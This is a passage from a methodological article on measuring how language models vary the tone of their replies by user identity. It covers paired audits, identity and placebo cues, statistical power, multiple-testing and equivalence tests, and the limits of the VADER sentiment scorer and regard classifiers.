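# Measuring Differences in the Tone Language Models Take with Different Users

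## What a tone difference is and how a paired audit looks for one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can word their replies differently depending on what the input suggests about the person asking. Researchers want to know whether these differences depend on the user's group, for example whether women get more encouragement than men for the same question, or whether immigrants get more cautious replies than people born in the country. The usual test is to send the same request several times, changing only the detail that indicates who is asking, and compare the replies.

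Suppose a chatbot stores its users' first names, and that Emily and Lakisha each type, "How can I get promoted this year?" The chatbot tells Emily, "Ask your manager to put you in charge of the next client project." It tells Lakisha, "You might consider asking your manager whether you could perhaps take charge of the next client project." It gives both women the same advice and refuses neither, but Lakisha could reasonably conclude that her chances are worse. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) start from a contrast like this in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, and argue that audits that only count refusals will miss it.

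Tone here means the warmth, politeness, formality, confidence or condescension with which a reply addresses the user. Content means the facts, advice, options and refusals in the reply. An identity cue is the part of the input that suggests who the user is, such as the stored name, a stated identity, a dialect or a level of education. A scorer turns a reply into a tone score, and can be a word list, a trained classifier, a language model prompted to rate replies, or a human rater. The tone gap is the average difference in that score between replies to two user groups. The replies to Emily and Lakisha alone do not establish a tone gap, because chatbots vary their wording from one run to the next and Emily might have got the hedged version if she had asked again.

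### Whose identity is at stake

Most older work on algorithmic fairness concerns people whom a system ranks or describes, such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call this third-person fairness and distinguish it from first-person fairness, which is fairness toward the chatbot's user. One conversation can involve both. In their example, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. The letter could harm Emily by underselling her, and the chatbot could harm Lakisha by talking down to her while drafting it. Tone audits examine how the chatbot treats the user, who in this example is Lakisha.

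A user's identity is also different from a persona, which is a character the model is instructed to play. Much research prompts a model to answer as a member of some group would, often to simulate survey respondents. The resulting text can look like audit data because the prompts contain the same group labels. But a curt reply from a model playing an elderly man is evidence about how the model imagines elderly men talking. An audit of how the model treats elderly men as users needs replies written to them.

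### The audit, step by step

A paired audit (some papers call it a counterfactual audit) begins with the choice of requests. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for career advice, all neutral and professional to avoid triggering safety filters. It helps if the right answer does not depend on who is asking, because then it cannot explain a difference between the replies. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) kept only medical questions whose answer is the same for every race and gender, and their salary questions supply every legitimate determinant of pay. They also required each reply to be only a yes, a no or a dollar figure, which makes content easy to compare but leaves no tone to measure.

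The next step is to choose a cue that signals the user's identity. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each request, combining two ages, two genders and two origins to make eight identities. Tonneau and colleagues compared four ways of signalling that a user is Black, and their examples show that every cue conveys something besides identity.

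| Identity cue | Example from Tonneau and colleagues | What else comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A memory note giving the user's name as Tyrone | Hints of age, class or religion |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" for "I have had unexplained weight loss" | A change in the wording of the request itself |
| Earlier conversation | A previous chat about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric drive | A topic, a writing style, an interest in cars |
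| Explicit label | A memory note that the user is a Black male | The oddity of race coming up at all |

The choice of cue matters a good deal. For each request, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given with no cue, in two small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same kind of cue, but at about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. So how a group was signalled affected the answers more than which group it was. These results are about content, and tone might differ, but an auditor who tests only names has no grounds for a claim about Black users in general.

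The auditor then collects replies. In December 2025 and January 2026, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues collected one reply per request and identity from each of two models, a GPT-4 snapshot and LLaMA-3.1-70B, both of which were old by then. They set the models to a low level of randomness, which reduces the variation between repeated runs but doesn't remove it, and one reply is too few to measure how much remains. Auditors also tend to stop at the first message of a chat because, as Eloundou and colleagues explain, once the chatbot's first reply changes, a real user's next message might have changed too, and the rest of the stored conversation no longer fits.

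To score replies for hedging, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used a list of 18 markers such as "might", "perhaps" and "it depends". A program counts the matches per 100 words in each reply.

The last step is to compare within pairs. For request *i*, take the score of the reply to group A, subtract the score of the reply to group B, and call the result Dᵢ. The tone gap is the mean of these differences over all *n* requests:

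tone gap = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n

If a cell has several replies, the audit first averages each score over them. Some questions draw more hedging than others no matter who asks them. Subtracting within each request cancels this effect because it is present in both scores.

The hedging gap with the strongest statistical support in GPT-4's replies shows the scale of the differences such audits find. Replies to younger US-born men scored 0.73 on average and replies to older US-born women 0.40, a gap of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). The paper defines the score per 100 words, yet every hedging average it prints is a multiple of 1/30, as one would expect if the scores were raw counts averaged over 30 replies. If so, the 30 replies to younger men contained 22 hedging markers and the 30 to older women contained 12. Whether the scores are rates or counts, the younger men got, at most,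 about half an extra "might" per answer. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures of tone in each of two models, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, those 224 comparisons would yield about eleven "significant" results even if there were no real differences. They describe their results as exploratory, which seems right.

### What holding the request fixed secures, and what it leaves out

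If an auditor compared the replies that men and women got in real chats, a difference in tone could come from what they asked about. One group might ask more about code and the other more about cover letters. A paired audit keeps the request the same and changes only the cue, so any difference in score must come from the cue or from chance.

The drawback is that the audit deliberately removes real differences between groups in what they ask and how they phrase it. *The AI Gap (2025)*, which analyses 6,482 real prompts sent to language models, reports that users from higher social classes write shorter prompts in more abstract language. If a chatbot answers short, abstract prompts in one tone and long, concrete ones in another, rich and poor users will routinely get different treatment, but an audit that changes only the name in a fixed prompt will find no gap. Eloundou and colleagues list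 this among the limits of their method.

An audit can also overstate the differences users encounter. Few people introduce themselves as a younger male immigrant professional before asking for career advice. Names are more realistic cues, but Eloundou and colleagues report that ChatGPT had access to a user's name in only about 15% of that user's chats in late 2024. A paired audit therefore estimates how a cue affects the reply when the cue is present. The overall difference between two groups' experiences could be larger or smaller than that effect.

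### The same test on people

Economists and sociologists used paired audits on employers and landlords long before chatbots existed, at first with trained actors and later in writing. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They picked names that Massachusetts birth certificates tied strongly to one race, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which failed that check. For most advertisements, they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name.

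Résumés with White-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The difference can be attributed to the names because they were assigned at random, and the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other. When a study uses actors, a critic can always say that one was a little more polished than the other, or that they knew the purpose of the study and behaved accordingly.

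Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge several weaknesses in their study, most of which also apply to audits of chatbots. Some employers may not have noticed the name or inferred race from it. People with distinctively Black names may not be typical of Black applicants. A callback is also a crude outcome, since it doesn't show whether the applicant would get the job or what it would pay. Nor does it measure tone, because an employer who doesn't reply is neither warm nor cold.

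A later experiment did measure tone. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 local public offices across the United States in spring 2015: school districts, libraries, sheriffs, county treasurers, job centres and county clerks. Each email asked a simple question, about opening hours or the documents needed to enrol a child in school, and was sent under one of four names: Jake Mueller, Greg Walsh, DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington. This is closer to a chatbot audit than the résumé study is, because the person who asks the question also gets the answer.

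Offices replied to 71.66% of the emails with white-sounding names and 67.96% of those with Black-sounding names. Giulietti and colleagues counted a reply as cordial if it addressed the sender by name or contained a greeting or courtesy word from a short list ("Hi", "Dear", "Thank" and the like). They found that 73.52% of replies to white-sounding names were cordial, against 67.9% of replies to Black-sounding names, a wider gap than the one in the reply rate. Tone differed, but the other measured features of the replies, length (about 171 words on average) and delay (about a day), did not differ detectably. Length is only a rough stand-in for content, though, and nobody checked whether the answers were equally correct. The true gap in tone may be larger, since only offices that replied could be scored and the least friendly ones may not have replied.

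Chatbots are easier to audit than clerks in one respect, because researchers can clear a chatbot's memory and send it the identical request a thousand times. Giulietti and colleagues could not send an office the same email under two names without raising suspicion. When they wrote again six weeks later, they changed the question and gave the sender a job title.

### Hard cases between tone and content

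Tone and content are mixed together in real replies, so auditors have to decide how to separate them. One workable test is to reduce each reply in a pair to a list of its claims and recommendations. Differences between the lists count as content, and any remaining differences between the full replies count as tone.

This test doesn't classify all hedging the same way. "You might ask your manager" and "Ask your manager" reduce to the same item, but "This usually works" and "This works" do not, because the first makes a weaker claim. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues always treat hedging as tone, but their list of hedges includes "it depends", which gives the user some information, and their list of negative words includes "unlikely" and "risk", which give more. The two versions in their example also differ in content. The confident one reads "You should take the lead on visible projects", and the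 cautious one suggests "taking on additional responsibilities", if appropriate. Leading a visible project is better career advice than taking on extra duties, so a user who got the cautious version got worse advice as well as a less confident tone.

Simpler vocabulary is a difference in tone as long as only the words change, as when "high blood pressure" replaces "hypertension". In practice, simplification tends to remove detail too. When Eloundou and colleagues had a language model list differences between ChatGPT's replies to female and male names, it listed "uses simpler language" and "simplifies implementation details" separately. The second matters more to a programmer, because the simplified reply may leave out a line of code she needs.

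An extra warning counts as content because it adds an item to the response. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues in effect treat it the same way, since they look for safety disclaimers when they classify refusals and keep them apart from the tone scores. Warnings that inform nobody are harder to classify. A reminder to "consult a professional" that is given to a nurse but not to an engineer adds almost no information and may well come across as condescending. An auditor can reasonably report it as both content and tone, as long as the report shows the count.

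A shorter answer can be brisk, incomplete, or both. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues controlled length by asking for 120 to 150 words in a set format, and the group averages all fell between 146 and 156. This keeps differences in length from affecting the hedging score, but it also stops the models from giving one group a fuller answer than another, which might have been the difference users cared about most.

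Showing that a tone gap is wrong takes more than measuring it. Giulietti and colleagues argue that the missing greetings in their clerks' replies are a sign of prejudice. Clerks might ignore some senders because they expect them to need more help, but once a clerk is already writing a reply, adding a greeting takes almost no effort, so saving effort cannot explain leaving it out. This argument does not apply to a chatbot, which has no effort to save. Some adaptation is also welcome. A child who asks about fractions should not get an answer written for a mathematician. Whether adapting tone to a user is fair depends on what the user gains or loses by it, which a tone score does not measure.

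## Telling an identity effect from chance variation

A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early "perhaps" changes the probabilities for everything after it, so two replies to the same message can differ in tone from the first line on. A single pair of replies, such as Emily's and Lakisha's, therefore can't establish a tone gap.

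Auditors can set a model to choose the most likely continuation every time. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this setting to keep random variation out of its comparisons. But chatbots normally sample their replies, so the setting tests conditions few users encounter. It also does not always remove randomness from commercial models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, audited five models with the randomness setting at zero, and two of the services still added randomness they could not control.

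### The net rate

Random variation does the most damage when an auditor counts suspicious-looking pairs. Eloundou and colleagues, who correct for this with a net rate, give the example of a request for projects in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes reads as an education subject and sometimes as an engineering one. An education answer for a woman beside an engineering answer for a man looks like a stereotype. Let *a* be the probability that a woman gets the education answer and *b* the probability that a man does. If the auditor draws one reply for each, independently:

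stereotyped pairs (woman education, man engineering) = a(1 − b)

reversed pairs (woman engineering, man education) = (1 − a)b

net rate = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = a − b

Suppose both probabilities are 0.5, so that the name makes no difference. A quarter of the pairs will look stereotyped and another quarter will look like the reverse, so the net rate is zero. An auditor who counted only the stereotyped pairs would report a 25% rate of stereotyping in a chatbot that ignores gender. If *a* rises to 0.6, the two shares become 30% and 20%, and the net rate is 10 points, which equals the difference in how often women and men get the education answer.

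The result holds for any number of different replies. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that groups A and B get reply *y*, and let S be the set of ordered pairs (y, z) for which giving *y* to A and *z* to B would fit the stereotype. Then:

net rate = sum over S of [p(y)q(z) − p(z)q(y)]

When both groups' replies come from the same distribution, p and q are identical, so every term is p(y)p(z) − p(z)p(y), which is zero. An auditor can apply the formula to tone by letting S contain the pairs in which the first reply is more condescending.

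The proof assumes the scorer's verdict depends only on the two texts. A scorer who knows which reply went to the woman may see a stereotype in either arrangement, and then the two counts no longer cancel. A net rate of zero also doesn't prove equal treatment. Women might get more condescension than men on one request and less on another, or the replies might differ in a way the scorer wasn't looking for.

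### Repeating and pairing

Eloundou and colleagues list three sources of randomness in their rate: which name they pick for a group, which reply the model produces, and how the scorer happens to rate it. They draw two names per group for each request, which yields four comparisons where one name per group would yield one. The choice of requests adds a fourth source. For a tone score, a simple formula shows what repetition can do about the last of these and about the model's sampling:

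variance of the tone gap = (τ² + 2σ²/k) / n

Here *n* is the number of requests, and *k* is the number of replies each group gets to each request. σ² is the variance of the score across replies to the same input, and τ² is how much the true gap varies from one request to the next. More replies per request reduce only the σ² part, while more requests reduce both. An auditor collecting 1,000 replies therefore gets a more precise average from many requests with one reply per group than from a few requests with many replies per group.

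If an audit collects only one reply for each combination of request and user identity, it can't separate chance variation from real differences between requests. When the tone gap favours men on some requests and women on others, the auditor can't tell which of the two is responsible. Sending the same input twice solves this. Any difference between the two replies is chance variation, and the auditor can compare the tone gap with the typical size of that difference.

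The *n* in the formula counts requests, not replies. We can learn a lot about one career question from a thousand replies to it, but very little about career advice in general. To account for this, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which has around 2 billion data points, averages all the scores for each entity before any test. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "I'm Black" or "I'm White" to posts by people in distress. Each of their six models wrote nearly 21,000 replies to 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts. The researchers also averaged within each post first, so their tests treated those replies as 654 observations.

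Comparing replies to the same request matters just as much. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rate job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, then reran a subset with reworded instructions. In that subset, the Black-sounding names happened to be on weaker applications, so the rewording seemed to turn the ratings against Black applicants, with a raw gap of 0.32. When they separated the effect of the name from that of the application, the gap shrank to 0.01.

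### Effect size and the number of requests

A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups really received the same treatment. It depends on the size of the gap and on the number of observations, so an auditor also needs a measure of size alone. The usual one is Cohen's d, which is the mean of the paired differences divided by their standard deviation. For a paired t-test, the standard test of whether such a mean differs from zero, the two are related by

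t = d√n

and a *t* beyond about 2 is significant at the 5% level. If the differences follow a bell curve, d = 0.5 means that group A's reply gets the higher score on about 69% of requests. At d = 0.1 the figure is 54%, barely better than a coin toss.

With enough data, even tiny effects produce very small p-values. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured the probability that ten open models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" or "lazy" as descriptions of people who wrote in different varieties of English. Negative adjectives were more probable after African American English than after standard American English, with t = 54 but an effect size of d = 0.184. The same d from 30 requests would give t = 1, which is not significant. Abdullah and Orji point out that their tests treat related observations as independent, and they base no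 claim on p-values alone.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of gaps compatible with the data, in the units of the score. In the audit of career advice by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, GPT-4's hedging gap between younger US-born men and older US-born women was 0.33, with d = 0.50. Dividing the gap by d gives a standard deviation of 0.66 for the differences. The standard error is 0.66/√30, or 0.12, so an interval of two standard errors on either side of the gap runs from 0.09 to 0.57. The published interval, which comes from resampling the prompts 10,000 times, is almost the same. If the scores are counts, the lower end is about one extra hedge in every eleven replies.

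The same quantities determine how many requests an audit needs. Significance at the 5% level takes a gap of 1.96 standard errors. Chance may push the measured gap below the true one, so for an 80% chance of success the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives d√n = 2.80, or

n = 7.84 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes about 32 requests, and the number needed quadruples each time the effect size halves, so d = 0.2 takes 196 and d = 0.1 takes 784.

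With 30 prompts, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues had a reasonable chance of detecting effects of about d = 0.5, and they acknowledge that they could have missed smaller ones. If the true effect was 0.2, they had roughly a one in five chance of detecting it. A result from 30 prompts is significant only if the measured d is about 0.37 or more, so an audit of this size that detects an effect of 0.2 will measure it as nearly twice its true size or more.

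### 224 comparisons in one audit

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report the two largest gaps in hedging and in sentiment for each model. They scored sentiment with VADER, a word-list program whose overall scores run from −1 to +1. In the table below, the higher-scoring group comes first.

| Model and measure | Groups compared | Gap (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hedging | Younger US-born men, older US-born women | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) | 0.012 |
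| GPT-4, hedging | Younger immigrant men, older US-born women | 0.37 (0.03 to 0.70) | 0.033 |
| LLaMA, hedging | Younger immigrant women, younger immigrant men | 0.20 (−0.01 to 0.41) | 0.058 |
| LLaMA, hedging | Younger immigrant women, older US-born men | 0.23 (−0.04 to 0.51) | 0.088 |
| GPT-4, sentiment | Older US-born men, younger US-born men | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.164 |
| GPT-4, sentiment | Older US-born men, older immigrant men | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.27) | 0.171 |
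| LLaMA, sentiment | Younger immigrant men, older immigrant women | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) | 0.047 |
| LLaMA, sentiment | Younger US-born men, older immigrant women | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.44) | 0.070 |

In the last row, the interval excludes zero even though the p-value is above 0.05. This can happen because the interval is for the average difference, while the p-value comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and doesn't use their exact values. When two sensible methods lead to different conclusions about whether a result is significant, the evidence is borderline.

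Three of these p-values are below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 11 among the audit's 224 comparisons, but the two counts can't be compared directly because the paper reports only eight of the 224 results, and none for politeness or negative words. The unreported results may include other p-values below 0.05.

The tests are also correlated. Each identity appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so a group that gets unusually few hedges by chance can produce several low p-values. The expected number of false positives is still about 11, but the actual number varies more than it would with independent tests. Both of GPT-4's significant hedging gaps involve older US-born women, whose average of 0.40 was the lowest of the eight groups, so the two gaps are closer to one finding than to two.

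The simplest correction for many tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/224, or about 0.0002, and the smallest p-value in the table is more than 50 times too large. Holm's method, which Goel and colleagues applied to 36 tests, starts from the same threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. None of the three p-values in the table would pass under Holm's method either. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those an auditor reports, but the p-value of 0.012 would pass only if at least 54 of the 224 comparisons did.

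Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of requests an audit needs. At Bonferroni's threshold for 224 tests, detecting d = 0.5 takes about 82 requests instead of 32, and d = 0.1 takes about 2,050. Planning fewer tests reduces the number needed. An auditor could make only three comparisons per measure, by age, gender and origin, with four of the eight identities on each side. Averaging the published group means this way gives GPT-4 a hedging score of 0.68 for younger users and 0.48 for older ones. GPT-4's gaps by gender and origin are much smaller, at 0.07 and 0.06, and LLaMA's gap by age is only 0.01. The means alone aren't enough to tell whether GPT-4's age gap exceeds chance, but it looks like a better candidate for a follow-up than the gap for "younger male users" in the paper's abstract.

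Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also call their findings "hypothesis-generating" and ask for replication. That description fits the evidence better than the phrase "systematic, model-specific disparities" in their abstract.

### Placebo cues

A gap that remains after correction shows that the cue changed the replies, but not that identity was the reason, because models also react to meaningless changes. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that differ trivially, mainly in the full stops after his initials. Across 168,700 replies to each wording, the share of "Yes" was about 87% for one and 95% for the other. With enough replies, almost any edit will produce a statistically significant difference. ChatGPT's answers to the ECE request were similarly erratic. They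 differed by name when the user asked for "5" projects, but not when the user asked for "some".

Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing the new wording with a set of equivalent ones. Their test estimates the "Yes" rate for each wording and reports a difference only if the new wording's rate is far from even the closest rate in the set. Most auditors could use a simpler check, a placebo cue, which changes the input without adding identity information. If the placebo moves the score as much as the identity cue does, the auditor has found that the model is sensitive to input changes in general, not that it is biased.

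*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the effect of an identity swap should be compared with that of a paraphrase. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it 14.1% of the time. The paper also revisits an earlier study of triage advice, using 100 cases, two LLaMA models and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertainty and adding colourful language. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase did, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

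Repeated sampling would not have caught the problem. Yang and colleagues also compared the effect of each edit with the variation between replies to the same unedited prompt. The effect exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Turning off the randomness doesn't help either, because a full stop in the prompt can still change the model's reply.

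A placebo has to change the prompt about as much as the identity cue it replaces. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a prompt, the smaller model changed its answer to one question in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. Comparing a long identity sentence with a one-word placebo would therefore exaggerate the effect of identity. A paraphrase may also accidentally change the prompt's meaning, which would make the placebo too strong and hide real effects. Yang and colleagues accept this limitation and say that a null result in their test means "no different from a paraphrase" rather than "no effect".

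Abdullah and Orji's study of dialect offers a good example of a placebo. In place of the dialect sentences, they gave the same ten models a trivial contrast, "the person who likes red" versus "the person who likes blue", and scored the same adjectives. Dialect shifted the scores more than colour did in every comparison, but only by factors of 1.03 to 1.51. In other words, a favourite colour had between two-thirds and 97% of the effect of a dialect. The contrast is also a small edit compared with rewriting a sentence in another variety of English, so a placebo of matching size might have closed more of the distance. (The study measures the probabilities of adjectives, not the tone of replies, though the same check would work for tone.)

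Abdullah and Orji respond that the evidence is the pattern of the shifts, not their size. For example, when the scenario was choosing a roommate, negative adjectives became more probable after African American English in all ten models. This is a fair point, because the comparison with colours ignores direction. If the shifts were random, their average size would still be above zero, but positive and negative shifts would tend to cancel out in a signed average. Yang and colleagues found shifts in a consistent direction when they swapped gender in biographies of professors and nurses. In Qwen3-32B, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but the changes consistently favoured "nurse" when the subject was made female.

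The tone gap is a signed average, so random reactions to wording tend to cancel over many requests. But a phrase can still shift every reply in the same direction for reasons unrelated to identity. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used the same eight identity sentences throughout and no placebo, so they can't rule this out. An auditor can guard against it by expressing each identity in several ways and including a neutral sentence of similar length as a placebo.

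Goel and colleagues included versions of each post with no added sentence and versions with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher". Occupations aren't perfect controls, since "student" hints at age, but they show how adding any personal detail affects a reply. On one dataset, Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed people's distress to their being immigrants in 34% of its replies to immigrants. For students and teachers, the models attributed the distress to their occupation in at most 1.4% of replies. General sensitivity to added text can't account for a difference that large.

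### Evidence of no meaningful difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups get the same treatment. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns claims that shrinking a model leaves its performance unchanged, notes that such a result is often "just an absence of resolution". Neither of GPT-4's two largest sentiment gaps is significant, for example, but the interval for the first extends to 0.28, above LLaMA's largest measured gap of 0.24. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-4 having no sentiment gap or a bigger one than LLaMA.

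To support a claim of no meaningful difference, an auditor first declares a margin Δ, the smallest gap that would matter. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true gap is −Δ or lower and the other of the hypothesis that it is +Δ or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. Equivalently, the auditor can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap falls between −Δ and +Δ. A small, noisy audit can't pass because its interval will be too wide.

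Vohra and Ravikiran used this method on decisions about people with different names. An earlier audit of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring, lending and medical triage with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They then ran equivalence tests, using the published gaps as margins.

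For ratings, the study found a Black–White difference of 0.047 points in favour of Black applicants, and the data excluded anything above 0.084, just inside the equivalence margin of 0.090. For rankings in hiring, the first interval ran from −0.15 to +0.20 positions, too wide to exclude a gap of 0.067. Adding 12,000 more ranked applications narrowed it to between −0.044 and +0.060, and the equivalence test passed. For rankings in lending and triage, the study was too imprecise to detect or rule out gaps of 0.067, so those null results are inconclusive. The intervals may be slightly too narrow, since they leave out the variation between repeated runs.

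They also planted gaps in the triage rankings to check that their method could detect a bias. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a planted gap of 0.10 had an interval that included zero. An auditor who reports no tone gap could run the same check by adding hedge words to a known share of one group's replies.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part. *Relative Bias* (2025) derives it from the variation among a set of baseline models. This avoids an arbitrary number, but passing the test only shows that a model is typical. If every chatbot talks down to the same group, they will all pass. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 percentage points on substantive grounds and repeats the test at 3 and 7, so readers who disagree with the choice can see whether it changes the result.

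If the true gap is zero, an audit needs about 8.6/d² requests to have an 80% chance of passing, where *d* is now the margin divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. Suppose an auditor decides that one extra hedge in every four replies is too little to matter. The standard deviation for GPT-4's hedging gap was 0.66, so *d* = 0.25/0.66 = 0.38 and the audit needs about 60 requests, twice as many as Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used. The auditor would still have to justify one in four, preferably with evidence about how much hedging a reader notices.

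## Scoring tone with word lists and classifiers

Researchers built many automatic tone scorers before chatbots were common, to rate tweets, requests between Wikipedia editors or the speech of police officers. A scorer that works on a tweet may not work on a page of career advice. The scorers also measure different things. Sentiment is how positive the wording is, and regard is how favourably the text portrays a person or group. Politeness and empathy are closer to what a tone audit is meant to measure, since both concern how a speaker treats the person addressed.

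### Sentiment

VADER, which Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used to score sentiment, combines a word list with a few rules. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms and asked ten people to rate each one from −4 to +4. They kept just over 7,500, dropping any that had an average rating of zero or on which the raters disagreed too widely. "Okay" is rated 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

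The rules adjust these values for context. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the details for the version in NLTK, a Python library for processing text. A negation among the three preceding words multiplies a word's value by −0.74, so "not good" is worth −1.41. "Very" strengthens the word after it by 0.293. The program then adds up all the values, adjusts the total for exclamation and question marks, and converts the result, *x*, to a compound score between −1 and +1:

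compound score = x / √(x² + 15)

This formula flattens quickly. The table gives the score for a text whose only scored word is "good", repeated.

| Number of "good"s | x | Compound score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.995 |

The first "good" in a text raises its VADER score by 0.44, but the eleventh through twentieth together raise it by only 0.015. The sentence "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny", from vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, already scores 0.83. An encouraging 150-word reply about someone's career could easily contain ten positive words, and a reply with twice as many would get practically the same score.

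The same gap can therefore reflect very different amounts of warmth. LLaMA's largest sentiment gap in the career-advice audit was 0.24. Raising a score from 0 to 0.24 takes about one point of *x*, or half the value of one "good", while raising it from 0.74 to 0.98 takes nearly 15 points, or about eight "good"s. An average over many replies mixes gaps from both parts of the scale.

Flattening also lets a few negative replies shift a group's average a lot. Suppose all 30 replies to one group score 0.98, and then two drop to −0.90 because they happen to discuss layoffs and debt. The group's average falls by 0.125, slightly more than GPT-4's largest sentiment gap of 0.12. An auditor should look at the individual scores before concluding that a model is cooler toward any group.

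vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* describes the compound score as a measure for a single sentence, and this suggests a simple repair: score each sentence separately and average. Ten sentences with one "good" each then average 0.44, and ten sentences with two each average 0.70. Scored as whole texts, they would get 0.980 and 0.995.

Scoring by sentence also avoids two problems in the code that hardly matter in a tweet. First, the rule for "but" halves the value of every word before it and raises the value of every word after it by half. This works well for "the food is great, but the service is horrible". In a long reply, though, the first "but" changes the value of every scored word in the text. Second, when a word occurs more than once, NLTK's version uses the context of the first occurrence for all of them. If a reply contains one "not good" and later two plain "good"s, the program treats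 all three as negated. With no other scored words, the reply gets −0.74 instead of +0.53.

Even the cut-off for calling a text positive varies. Hutto and Gilbert used 0.05 in their 2014 tests, while vaderSentiment's documentation gives 0.5 as typical. A sentence whose only scored word is "good" is positive under the first cut-off and neutral under the second.

A deeper limitation is that sentiment depends on the subject as well as the tone. A doctor who explains a cancer diagnosis kindly has to use unpleasant words, and so does a chatbot that says it is sorry for a user's loss. Holding the request fixed removes most of this effect, but not all. If a chatbot warns only one group of users about the risks of asking for a raise, VADER will probably score the warning as negative sentiment, even though the groups' responses differ in content rather than tone.

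### Regard

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, a measure of how well or badly a text portrays a group, because sentiment was a poor guide to this. The researchers gave GPT-2 and other models openings such as "The woman worked as" and compared the completions for different groups. People labelled a few hundred completions for sentiment and regard, and the researchers used the regard labels to train a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for such tasks.

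Sentiment and regard often agree, but a sentence can use cheerful words and still portray someone badly, as in "He was thrilled to get his old job as a drug dealer back." It can also use sad words and portray someone well, as in "She died alone after a lifetime of caring for others." A word list would probably get the portrayal wrong in both cases.

Regard suits text about people. It would be a sensible way to score the reference letter in Eloundou and colleagues' example, where the question is whether the chatbot undersells Emily. It is much less useful for scoring how the chatbot treats Lakisha, who is asking for the letter, because the classifier was trained on third-person sentences and most replies to a user don't describe the user at all. Neither "Ask your manager to put you in charge of the next client project" nor the hedged version that Lakisha got in the opening example describes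 anyone.

When a reply does describe the user, it may score high for regard and still have a bad tone. "You're so articulate" is a compliment, and a regard classifier would presumably score it as one. If a chatbot said it only to users with Black-sounding names, many of them would rightly find it condescending.

### Politeness and respect

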